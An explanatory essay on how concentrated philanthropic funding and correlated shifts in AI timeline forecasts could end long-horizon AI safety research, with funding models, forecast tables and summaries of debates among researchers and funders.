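# Funding concentration, shared timeline updates and the abandonment of long-horizon AI safety research

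## AI timelines, long-horizon safety research and who pays for it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The companies that build the leading systems do some of this research. Independent researchers and those at nonprofit institutes and universities depend heavily on a small number of philanthropic donors and the organisations that advise those donors.

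Over the past several years, many people in the field have come to expect powerful AI much sooner than they once did. This has raised the worry that if the few donors and the researchers around them shorten their forecasts at the same time, projects that need many years may lose their funding all at once, including projects that would have mattered if the forecasts turned out to be wrong.

### What an AI timeline is

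An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will have transformative effects on the world. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term for changes on the scale of a civilisation, such as the arrival of AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Other forecasters choose other thresholds, such as AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, so two people who name different years do not always disagree.

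People usually quote a timeline as a single year, the median, by which they think the chance of arrival is even. A forecast that Ord reproduces shows how much this leaves out. Its maker is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among those who expect AI early. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median is 2030. His distribution peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His 80% interval, which leaves off the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord also splits the forecast by American presidential term (the last column here follows by subtraction):

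| When the AI arrives | Probability | Chance that it has still not arrived at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 72% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 37% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 24% |
| Later | 24% | |

Suppose a student begins a doctorate in late 2026 and other people can use the results by January 2033. On Kokotajlo's forecast, there is a 37% chance that the results come before the AI does. For a new field that needs ten years to mature, the chance is 24%. Someone who heard only the median year, 2030, would guess much lower chances because, as Ord remarks, almost everyone takes "four years" to mean between three and five. Another forecaster could have the same median but put all her probability between 2029 and 2031. If research is useful only when it comes before the AI, neither project would have any chance of being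 useful on her forecast.

A timeline update is a change in this distribution after new evidence or argument. An update can move the median years earlier while barely changing the long right-hand tail, or it can shrink the tail while leaving the median where it was. The value of slow research depends mostly on the tail, so the second kind of update reduces it more, even though a forecast quoted as a single year would not show the change. Some people in the field seem to consider only the peak of the distribution. In a comment on Vladimir Nesov's Alignment Forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), David Manheim complained that people were treating their likeliest outcome as effectively certain. In Kokotajlo's case, that would mean planning for 2028 and ignoring nearly three quarters of the forecast.

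### Slow work and fast work

Long-horizon work is research or training that its backers expect to pay off only after many years. Ord's examples include doing foundational research, getting a PhD and founding a new research field.

Agent foundations is the standard example of the foundational kind. It is mathematical research on what goals, agency and sound reasoning are, and its practitioners mean it to support the alignment of very capable AI, that is, the task of making such systems pursue what people want. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, surveyed its open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agent of textbook theory stands outside the world it acts on. It knows how each possible action leads to an outcome, compares the outcomes and takes the best. A real AI system is a physical part of the world, and this breaks the textbook account in several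 places:

- The system will in fact take only one action, and it is unclear how to define what would have followed from the others.
- Its model of the world has to fit inside the world, so the model cannot be complete.
- It may alter its own parts or build a more capable successor, and then it needs grounds for trusting reasoning that it cannot follow step by step.

A partial answer to any of these questions is of little use to an engineer who must make next year's model safer, but researchers hope that a full answer would still hold for systems very different from today's.

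A doctorate takes about five years, much of its value comes from the career that follows, and a new field takes even longer to build. Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. A funder who wanted results within two years would have had little reason to back it at the start.

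Other safety work applies to present models within a year or two. At the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI described chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works towards an answer. Developers can use the method now, but Korbak presented it as a temporary opportunity because it works only while models reason in a form that people can read. The risk for such work is that transformative AI comes late, when systems may have changed so much that methods fitted to today's models no longer apply. Ord therefore advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to the present.

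A research line is a group of projects that share a question and a method, so funders tend to judge them together. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a survey in which Kirchner and colleagues sorted the alignment literature into five clusters. The foundational cluster includes agent foundations, causal incentives, which analyses what a system's training rewards in practice, and natural abstractions, which asks whether very different minds would settle on the same concepts. Another cluster includes the alignment of language models, adversarial training and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Each of these topics is one research line or several. A grant officer who decides that agent foundations will come too late applies that judgment to every project in the line, including the good ones.

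### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It researches causes and recommends grants, and says it has supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Forbes India, Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which recommends almost all of the couple's grants.

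Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises rounds in which invited evaluators recommend grants. Donor advisers find projects for wealthy people to fund. One of them, Longview Philanthropy, recommends grants for donors giving over $1 million a year to make and also runs its own funds, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Coefficient Giving paid some of Longview's early operating costs.

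Company-linked foundations are newer. The main example in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, is the OpenAI Foundation. This nonprofit owns a large stake in OpenAI and has a programme for what it calls AI resilience.

Governments also fund safety research. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund whose backers include AI companies and philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays university-led teams to work on interpretability, control and robustness. AI Forge's current awards last about one year, which is too short to fund a doctorate.

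### The claim in four links

The worry about money is a causal chain:

1. A few sources supply most of the money.
2. Their beliefs about timelines move together.
3. A change of belief moves the money.
4. The work stops, and is hard to restart.

Any one of the four links can fail even if the others hold. Someone who thinks each link is 80% likely to hold, given that the earlier ones do, should put the chance that all four hold at about 40%.

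Grant records help show how concentrated the funding is, but it is hard to count the independent funders and decision-makers. According to Manifund, Moskovitz's money now reaches the field through Coefficient Giving, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, where he joined Tallinn as a second funder, and through Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform that Tallinn also supports. Most of the money in these three channels therefore comes from two people. One donor's grants can also draw on several people's judgements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve people who evaluated applications for Tallinn alone. New donors do not necessarily spread the risk, because they may favour other causes. When Open Philanthropy changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the outside donors it advised had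 given more than $300 million, mostly for global health.

People make a correlated update when they revise their timelines at about the same time because they share evidence, sources or advisers. Two donors who disagree, one with a median of 2030 and the other with a median of 2045, can still both move two years earlier in the same month. Forecasts can also move in opposite directions. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later, while that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI who has long timelines, has moved earlier. Researchers can use surveys, repeated forecasts and funders' own testimony to measure how closely beliefs move together. Laboratory experiments on herding test the narrower question of whether people copy one another when they should be weighing their own evidence.

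A funder can also shorten its timeline without changing its grants. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability that AI arrives early or late from "leverage", the impact that a given strategy would have in each case. A funder that now thinks early AI is more likely, but could achieve far more if AI came late, may have no reason to move any money. Growing budgets also make a shift away from long-horizon research harder to see. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety to more than double between 2025 and 2026. If it does, long-horizon research could lose half its share of that spending and still receive as much money as before.

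We can use a formal model to calculate how large an update must be to push a project below the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. But only grant records and funders' stated reasons can show whether any funder has turned down a project because of such an update. Ord suspects that people working on the AI transition may have moved from hedging against early AI to betting on it, though he says he is not sure because the full portfolio of work is hard to know.

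Research may continue after a grant ends if another donor steps in or a university post covers the time. Restarting it later is hard if the few people who held most of the knowledge have taken other jobs, and easier if they wrote it down. Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could direct the work of future AI researchers, in which case research that stops early keeps some of its value. Case histories from AI safety offer evidence on whether research survives the loss of a grant, but they are recent. Other sciences lost a main funder long enough ago for historians and economists to count how many researchers returned.

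### Changed minds, lost money and abandoned approaches

A research line can shrink for different reasons that can look much the same from outside. A funder may have as much money as before but decide to spend it on something else. A funder that has lost money, in a market crash for instance, cuts fast and slow projects alike. Researchers may also give up an approach themselves, because the mathematics went nowhere or they found a better problem, in which case applications fall before grants do. The claim covers only funders that changed their minds because of timelines. It excludes those that dropped a line because its results disappointed, which is what funders are supposed to do.

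The causes can also be hard to tell apart. Researchers read the same forecasts as their funders, and one who concludes that her proof will come too late may leave a paid post voluntarily. In that case, shared beliefs rather than concentrated funding ended the work, and more donors would not have kept her. Another may leave before her funder has decided anything, because she expects it to lose interest.

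Several funding cuts in 2026 could easily be miscounted as responses to shorter timelines. In August the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, closed it, partly because of what they described as institutional friction over certain kinds of grant. In October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has paused its PhD fellowship, which is clearly long-horizon funding, and is taking no applications this autumn while it reassesses the programme. Manifund records no further reason for the pause. Shorter timelines may have contributed to it, but so may many other factors.

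## A model of how one changed forecast can end a line of research

Suppose a funder judges every grant by one rule. It estimates how much good a dollar would do if the research finished before transformative AI arrived, multiplies that by the chance of finishing in time, and funds the grant if the result clears its funding bar. Under this rule, a new forecast can end a line of research even if the quality of the research and the funder's wealth haven't changed. The inputs below are invented for illustration.

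### One funder

A dollar spent on a line of research is worth V × P(T > L), where T is the number of years until transformative AI arrives, L is the number of years the line needs, and V is the good a dollar does if the line finishes in time. The bar for funding is 0.7. The slow line might be a new branch of theory, and the fast line a method for monitoring current models.

| | Slow line | Fast line |
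|---|---|---|
| Years needed (L) | 10 | 5 |
| Value per dollar if it finishes in time (V) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of finishing in time, before the update | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Expected value per dollar, before | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Chance of finishing in time, after the update | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected value per dollar, after | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Lowest chance at which the funder still pays | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Before the update, the slow line is the better investment. Afterwards it falls below the funding bar, and the funder drops every project in it because they all have the same V and L. The slow line could clear the bar with a much lower chance of success than the fast line, since it would achieve more if it succeeded. It still falls below because the update cuts its chance of success by three fifths, but the fast line's by only a third. If V instead ranged evenly from 2 to 4 across the slow line, the quarter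 of its projects with the highest V would still clear the bar.

A forecast with a long tail could preserve funding for the slow line of research. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 24% chance that the AI arrives after January 2037. Under that forecast, the slow line would be worth 0.72 and the funder would keep paying for it.

Small changes to the assumptions can also keep the line of research going. The rule assigns no value to research that AI overtakes, an assumption some researchers dispute. If unfinished work kept 5% of its value, the slow line would be worth 0.72 after the update. Forethought's distinction between probability and leverage implies that V might also be higher or lower in worlds where AI comes late.

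Real funders do use something like a bar. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving explained that one reason organisations the funder rates highly can still be short of money is that their extra spending would do some good, but with a lower return than the funder requires. The bar can also move. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If good projects do not multiply as fast as the money, the bar should fall, and at a bar of 0.55 the slow line would still be funded.

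Scarce staff time could have the opposite effect. Coefficient Giving calls it the main limit on its growth. Its post says that as timelines shortened, the AI teams put more effort into creating new organisations and closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. A funder short of staff time has reason to rank projects by the good they do per hour of a grantmaker's time, and could therefore reject a small, slow project that does enough good per dollar.

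Earlier models of AI safety spending dealt with when to spend. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single philanthropist choosing a spending schedule in light of AI timelines, growing capital and diminishing returns to research. In a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best peak spending rate is 3% a year if the median arrival date is around 2050, and 5% a year if it is a decade away. The post describes this as a toy model with many unrealistic simplifications, but it makes sense that spending would rise as timelines shorten. Shorter timelines can raise total safety spending in the same year that they end a slow line of research.

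### Several funders

Funders will reach different forecasts. Suppose that after the update their estimates of P(T > 10) follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. (A normal distribution allows impossible negative probabilities, but only about 2% of this one lies below zero.) Funders keep the slow line only if their estimate is at least 0.233, a third of a standard deviation above the mean. The average funder therefore drops it, but about 37% keep it. If funders disagreed less, with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about 5% would keep it.

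Suppose the slow line costs $10 million a year. If a single funder pays for all of it, the chance that the money stops is 63%. If five equal funders pay $2 million each and decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

Expected funding for the line is $3.7 million a year under either arrangement. With one funder, it has a 37% chance of getting the full $10 million and a 63% chance of getting nothing. With five, those chances fall to under 1% and about 10%, and it has an 89% chance of getting an amount in between.

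### Funders who move together

Funders who read the same forecasts and consult the same people are unlikely to decide independently. Let ρ be the correlation between any two funders' decisions, which is 0 if the decisions are independent and 1 if they always match. Let n be the number of equal funders and p each one's chance of continuing. The variance of the funded share, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is then

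p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

The formula is a sum in which each of the n funders contributes p(1 − p)/n² to the variance and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of funders contributes ρ times that amount. Adding funders shrinks 1/n towards zero but doesn't change ρ, so the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p).

The effective number of funders is the number of independent funders that would give the same variance, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, five funders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so even a hundred funders with ρ = 0.5 would be equivalent to fewer than two.

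| Correlation between decisions (ρ) | Effective number, for five funders | Ceiling, for any number of funders | Standard deviation of the line's money | Chance that all five stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | $2.2 million | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 10 | $2.6 million | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | $3.7 million | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $4.8 million | 63% |

The last column assumes that with probability ρ all five funders copy a single decision, and that otherwise they decide independently. It needs this assumption because ρ describes only pairs of funders. Analysts of credit risk use a different model for loans that default together, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no votes. Each voter's leaning combines a shared factor with private variation, and the vote depends on whether the leaning passes a threshold.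 Applied to the five funders with ρ = 0.5, that model gives a 38% chance that all of them stop, so the choice between the two models hardly matters here. In both, a higher correlation makes it more likely that all the funders stop or that none do. *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) describes the same pattern in lending, where a higher correlation makes it more likely that nearly all loans default or nearly none do.

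The threshold model also implies that funders' decisions are less correlated than their beliefs. If two funders' estimates of P(T > 10) have a correlation of 0.5, their decisions about the slow line have a correlation of only about 0.33. For their decisions to have a correlation of 0.5, their estimates would need a correlation of about 0.7. Using the measured correlation between funders' timelines directly in the formula would therefore overstate the danger.

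The effective number matches only the variance, so it can mislead when used to estimate other quantities. Raising 0.63 to the power 1.7, for example, gives a 46% chance of losing all the money, well above the 36% or 38% that the fuller calculations give.

A dominant funder can cancel the benefit of having several funders, even if they all decide independently. Suppose one funder supplies 80% of the money and four others supply 5% each. When shares are unequal, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/n in the formula. Here the sum is 0.65, so the effective number of funders is about 1.5. The chance that all five stop is still 10%, but there is a 63% chance that the line of research loses at least four fifths of its money.

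Correlation between the funders' forecasts also limits how much they know collectively. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit, 1/ρ, for equally good experts with a pairwise correlation of ρ. Five funders who all conclude that the slow line of research will produce results too late may therefore supply little more evidence than one.

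### When the spread matters

If every dollar does the same amount of good, and research can stop and restart without loss, a funder who wants to do the most expected good should value a steady $3.7 million and a 37% chance of $10 million equally. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued for this attitude to risk in general terms in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He wrote that philanthropists have less reason than investors to fear failure, because doing no good has no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

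Diminishing returns change the answer. Karnofsky's rough guess was that, for causes such as the risks from advanced AI, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He meant whole causes at the scale of tens of millions of dollars a year, but if the rule also holds for the slow line, a single all-or-nothing funder delivers, on average, 37% of the good that full funding would do. Five independent funders deliver 67% for the same average spending, because the first few million dollars produce most of the good. If the five have a correlation of 0.5 and copy one another as described above, the figure is 52%.

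The rule probably overstates the value of small sums, since a research group that loses most of its money may close. Suppose the slow line needs at least $6 million a year to survive. With five independent funders, at least three would have to stay, so the line would survive only 27% of the time, compared with 37% under a single funder. For research with a high minimum cost, such as a large laboratory, dividing the funding among independent donors can therefore make collapse more likely. Mathematical research by a few people costs less to sustain. If $2 million a year is enough, the line would survive 90% of the time with five funders.

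Another reason to avoid a complete stop is that research can be hard to restart. Suppose forecasts lengthen again after three years and every funder wants to resume. The line of research loses three years if the researchers return at once, but it could lose much more if they have settled into other work and nobody has trained successors. A single grant that continued through those years might have prevented most of that larger loss.

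### Hedging inside one funder

A single funder could get much of this benefit alone. Suppose it had funded the slow line up to the point where the last dollar just met its bar. When the chance of finishing in time falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that dollar is worth only 40% as much, and the funder can trim the budget until the last dollar meets the bar again. Under Karnofsky's rule, the trimmed budget is about 27% of the old one and still does about 67% of the good that full funding would do. Five independent funders making yes-or-no decisions reach the same 67% but spend 37% of the old budget on average.

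The total cut in the opening example therefore depends on the funder treating the line of research as a single yes-or-no choice. Some funders may have good reasons to do so, because a small programme still takes up a grantmaker's time and a group cut to a quarter of its size may be too small to function.

A funder can also hedge by splitting its budget among sets of beliefs, which Coefficient Giving calls worldview diversification. Karnofsky gave an example of how this can raise the expected good. There are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview gives it ten times the money but only doubles the good, for a total of 10 units. Splitting the budget evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units.

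A funder could likewise give a separate budget to a manager who expects long timelines. That manager might put P(T > 10) at 0.5, which would make the slow line worth 1.5 per dollar, and would therefore keep funding it.

Karnofsky recommended worldview diversification only for large funders who are highly uncertain between the views, and only when returns diminish strongly and no view is better than the others by orders of magnitude. He did not recommend it to someone giving $100,000 a year. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows how the allocation depends on assumptions, using a budget that has to cover two causes. In its set-up, a decision-maker who maximises expected value puts everything into one cause, while one who guards against the worst case splits the money equally.

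The philosophical argument for splitting a budget also applies poorly to timelines. The most compelling case for splitting, in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, is that people hold values with no common scale, such as different views on how much animals matter. But the arrival date of transformative AI is a question of fact, and a funder can put a probability on it. The calculation that cut the slow line of research already includes the 20% chance of a late arrival. To budget more for long timelines than that calculation supports, the funder has to distrust its own forecast or appeal to diminishing returns.

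*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out that a fixed split can also miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards, and that making them would require trades between worldviews. For instance, a long-timelines budget might have money to spare in a year when its best researchers are unavailable, while the short-timelines budget has urgent projects it cannot afford.

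Coefficient Giving currently divides its funding by worldview rather than by timeline. Its four worldviews are global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. AI safety falls mainly under catastrophic risk, so a timeline update can move money from slow to fast research without changing the division between worldviews. The AI programme does some hedging. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams, according to Coefficient Giving, "hedge across different possible timelines". The head of the programme, whose own timelines have shortened, thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI comes late. Coefficient Giving has not said how much money the hedge covers.

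An internal split works like several funders only if the people in charge of each part are free to disagree. In *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, Good Ventures says it will imagine each budget as a different person with different values. But the people who run those budgets may still share a director, colleagues and sources. If five internal budgets had a correlation of 0.9 between their decisions, they would act like about 1.1 independent funders.

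Someone would also have to stop the leadership from emptying the long-timelines budget after the next timeline update. Coefficient Giving lists the ability to redirect resources quickly when its beliefs shift as one benefit of working across worldviews. That flexibility helps it pursue new opportunities, but the slow line of research would be less likely to lose its funding if the funder had less flexibility.

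## Arguments over whether shorter timelines make slow research worth less

If shorter timelines make slow research a poor use of money, then funders who all cut it in the same year were right to do so. People in the field with the same forecasts still disagree about whether shorter timelines have this effect, because they disagree about whether slow work can be postponed and how much a half-finished theory is worth.

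### Whether slow work can wait

The main argument for cutting slow research is that funders should first support work that would help if advanced AI arrives soon, because that work can't be postponed. If AI turns out to be further off, they can start the slow research then.

Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a six-year project has a 37% chance of finishing before the AI arrives if it starts in late 2026 and a 24% chance if it starts in late 2030, so waiting loses about a third of the expected successes. But there is a roughly even chance that the AI will have arrived by late 2030, and a funder that waited would then never pay for the project. About 48% of the projects it did pay for would finish in time. If the funder pays the whole cost at the start, waiting therefore gives more successes per dollar spent on slow work, and the funder can use the unspent money for fast work in the meantime.

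This comparison assumes that the same project will be available in 2030 at the same price. Some work has to be done in sequence over years, and extra money at the end cannot speed it up. Ten people cannot complete one doctorate in six months, and a field needs one generation of researchers to train the next. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. If a research field grew at those rates, a three-year pause would leave it a quarter to a half smaller at every later date than it would otherwise have been, even if all its researchers stayed.

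The argument for waiting is stronger for work that money can buy quickly later. Commenting on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap. A funder persuaded by this could shrink a slow line of research to the smallest group that can still teach newcomers. Closing the group would defeat the purpose of waiting, because the funder could no longer expand it later.

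Fewer people are also preparing for early arrival. In his essay for Forethought, Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project comes too late. The circumstances of early arrival are also easier to predict. If transformative AI came in 2028, it would probably involve the same companies and much the same technology. By 2035 the leading companies could be different, and Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. A detailed plan for influencing today's companies could be useless by then. Theory that assumes no particular kind of system is less likely to become obsolete, so unpredictability is a stronger argument against long-range policy plans than against agent foundations.

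People's views on the overall danger from AI can lead them to favor work for either an early or a late arrival of advanced AI. Someone who thinks the danger is low may expect most of it to come from an unusually early arrival, when the world is least prepared. Someone who thinks the danger is very high may conclude that humanity survives only if it has a lot of time, so only work for a late arrival is likely to matter.

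### How much a funder could achieve in each case

Forethought's research note on leverage compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The leverage of work meant to prevent an AI takeover is how far it lowers the probability of a takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if people would have ruined the future anyway.

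Two contributors, whom Forethought identifies as Mia and Will, estimated the second quantity. Each gave probabilities for four things going well, in each case assuming no takeover and that the earlier ones had gone well. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a rough value for the future.

| | Mia: 2027 | Mia: 2035 | Mia: 2045 | Will: 2027 | Will: 2035 | Will: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
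| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and different groups strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
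| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four figures for 2045 in fact multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but the order of the three scenarios stays the same.

Both contributors, Mia and Will, rate arrival in 2035 highest. They think a very early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian countries, especially China, more influence. Focusing on 2027 over 2035 makes sense only if a person could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario on Mia's figures, or 54% more on Will's.

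Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. It leans towards 2035 for funders, because in a short period the field would run out of skilled people before it ran out of money, and funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on arrival dates around 2045.

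The numbers only partly support this advice. Forethought didn't estimate how much a funder or a researcher could reduce the risk in each scenario, so it bases the difference between its advice to the two groups on argument. It calls the work a rough research note and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Differences in probability could also reverse the advice. On Mia's figures, a funder equally able to reduce the risk in 2027 and 2035 should favour 2027 if it thinks that scenario is at least 29% more likely.

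Even if the advice to funders is right, it doesn't protect all slow research equally. An arrival in 2035 leaves about nine years, which is enough for a doctorate and several years of research, but a new field that needs ten years to mature would be slightly late.

### Planning over a broad forecast

Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In his essay for Forethought, he gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people still disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that many equally able people are wrong. Most of these well-informed people also have wide distributions, including the ones known for short timelines.

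He gives the example of a book, which needs about five years from the first plan to real influence. He thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. By the same reasoning, a project that pays off in 2038 keeps half its value, and would have to be more than twice as good as an immediate alternative to be worth choosing. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that finished in January 2033 would have to be 2.7 times as good.

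Ord thinks differences of this size are common, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Besides research, doctorates and new fields, his list of slow projects includes:

- founding an organisation or building a movement;
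- writing a book;
- making a major career change, or rising through a government or large organisation;
- training promising students in AI safety or governance.

Several of these can grow for years without their founder. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. His examples are successes, though, and he doesn't say how many slow projects failed.

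A broad forecast also makes the case for slow work less sensitive to new evidence. Ord puts the chance that the AI has not yet arrived at 80% in five years' time and 50% in 2038, a fall of about four percentage points a year. If he moved the whole forecast two years earlier, a ten-year project's chance of finishing in time would fall from about 59% to 50%. In the model above, the update that ended the slow line cut that chance from 50% to 20%. Someone with Ord's forecast would have to change their mind much more for the chance to fall that far.

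He does recommend hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He also suspects that the field may already be betting on early arrival, but the only evidence he offers is that he sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. That is weak evidence, since people tend to plead for work they think is scarce.

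### Handing unfinished theory to AI

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues that a theory can be worth starting on even if people would need decades to make it practical and only a few years, or months, remain before AI progress becomes very rapid. He expects AI systems to assist with alignment research, or to do it themselves, before then. Researchers who have already developed part of a theory can direct those systems to continue it, rather than rely more completely on the AI's judgement about what is worth studying.

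He applies this mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and methods for controlling AI are more plausibly useful in the short term. It also changes what a theorist should do now. One commenter inferred that the most useful results would be a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it over, and evidence about whether the approach can work at all. Both are reasons to tackle the hardest part of a problem first.

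A commenter called Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines probably still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. At that discount, a slow project would have to be more than ten times as valuable as a fast one to remain the better choice, and far fewer projects would meet that threshold than under Ord's discount of a half or less. However, Charbel-Raphaël was writing about advanced AI arriving within months or a few years, while Ord averages over possible arrival dates spanning several decades.

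He also pointed out that time spent on theory is time not spent on existing models or on policy. How much this matters depends on what the theorists would do instead. Defenders of mathematical safety research argue that people suited to it are often less suited to machine-learning work, and that theory is cheap because it needs little computing power. If they are right, closing a theory group frees little money and may add few good engineers to other projects.

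Another objection was that agent foundations may be mistaken, and that AI systems could entrench its mistakes. This is a good reason to give AI systems several competing theories, along with the known objections to each. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in believing their work still matters. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but researchers who work on current models have an equally strong interest in the opposite conclusion.

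David Manheim agreed with Nesov and added a different defence. He argued that an early form of general AI could arrive soon while superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, remained a long way off, and that aligning the first might not solve alignment for the second. If he is right, mathematical safety research could still be useful after the date most timelines forecast, and calculations that treat that date as a deadline undervalue it.

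Commenters also disagreed about who would direct the AI systems doing research. Jurkovic thought AI companies' systems would never work on a theory unless the companies' leaders found it credible. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that outsiders could use publicly available models to research whatever they liked. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could speed it up.

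### AI research in 2026

AI systems have done enough research since Nesov wrote in April 2025 to test parts of his premise. Results in mathematics support it most. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

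OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one AI agent answering one prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders could not have used it to continue a theory of their own, which also weakens Wentworth's reply to Jurkovic.

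Most of the mathematics may well be sound. About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and had revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

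These results show that AI can advance human mathematics quickly when someone has stated the problem precisely. Much of agent foundations still lacks the definitions that a proof would need, as in the open problem about actions not taken. Theorists therefore have a reason to concentrate on definitions and leave more of the proofs to AI. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, which would be a step towards AI choosing the questions too. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

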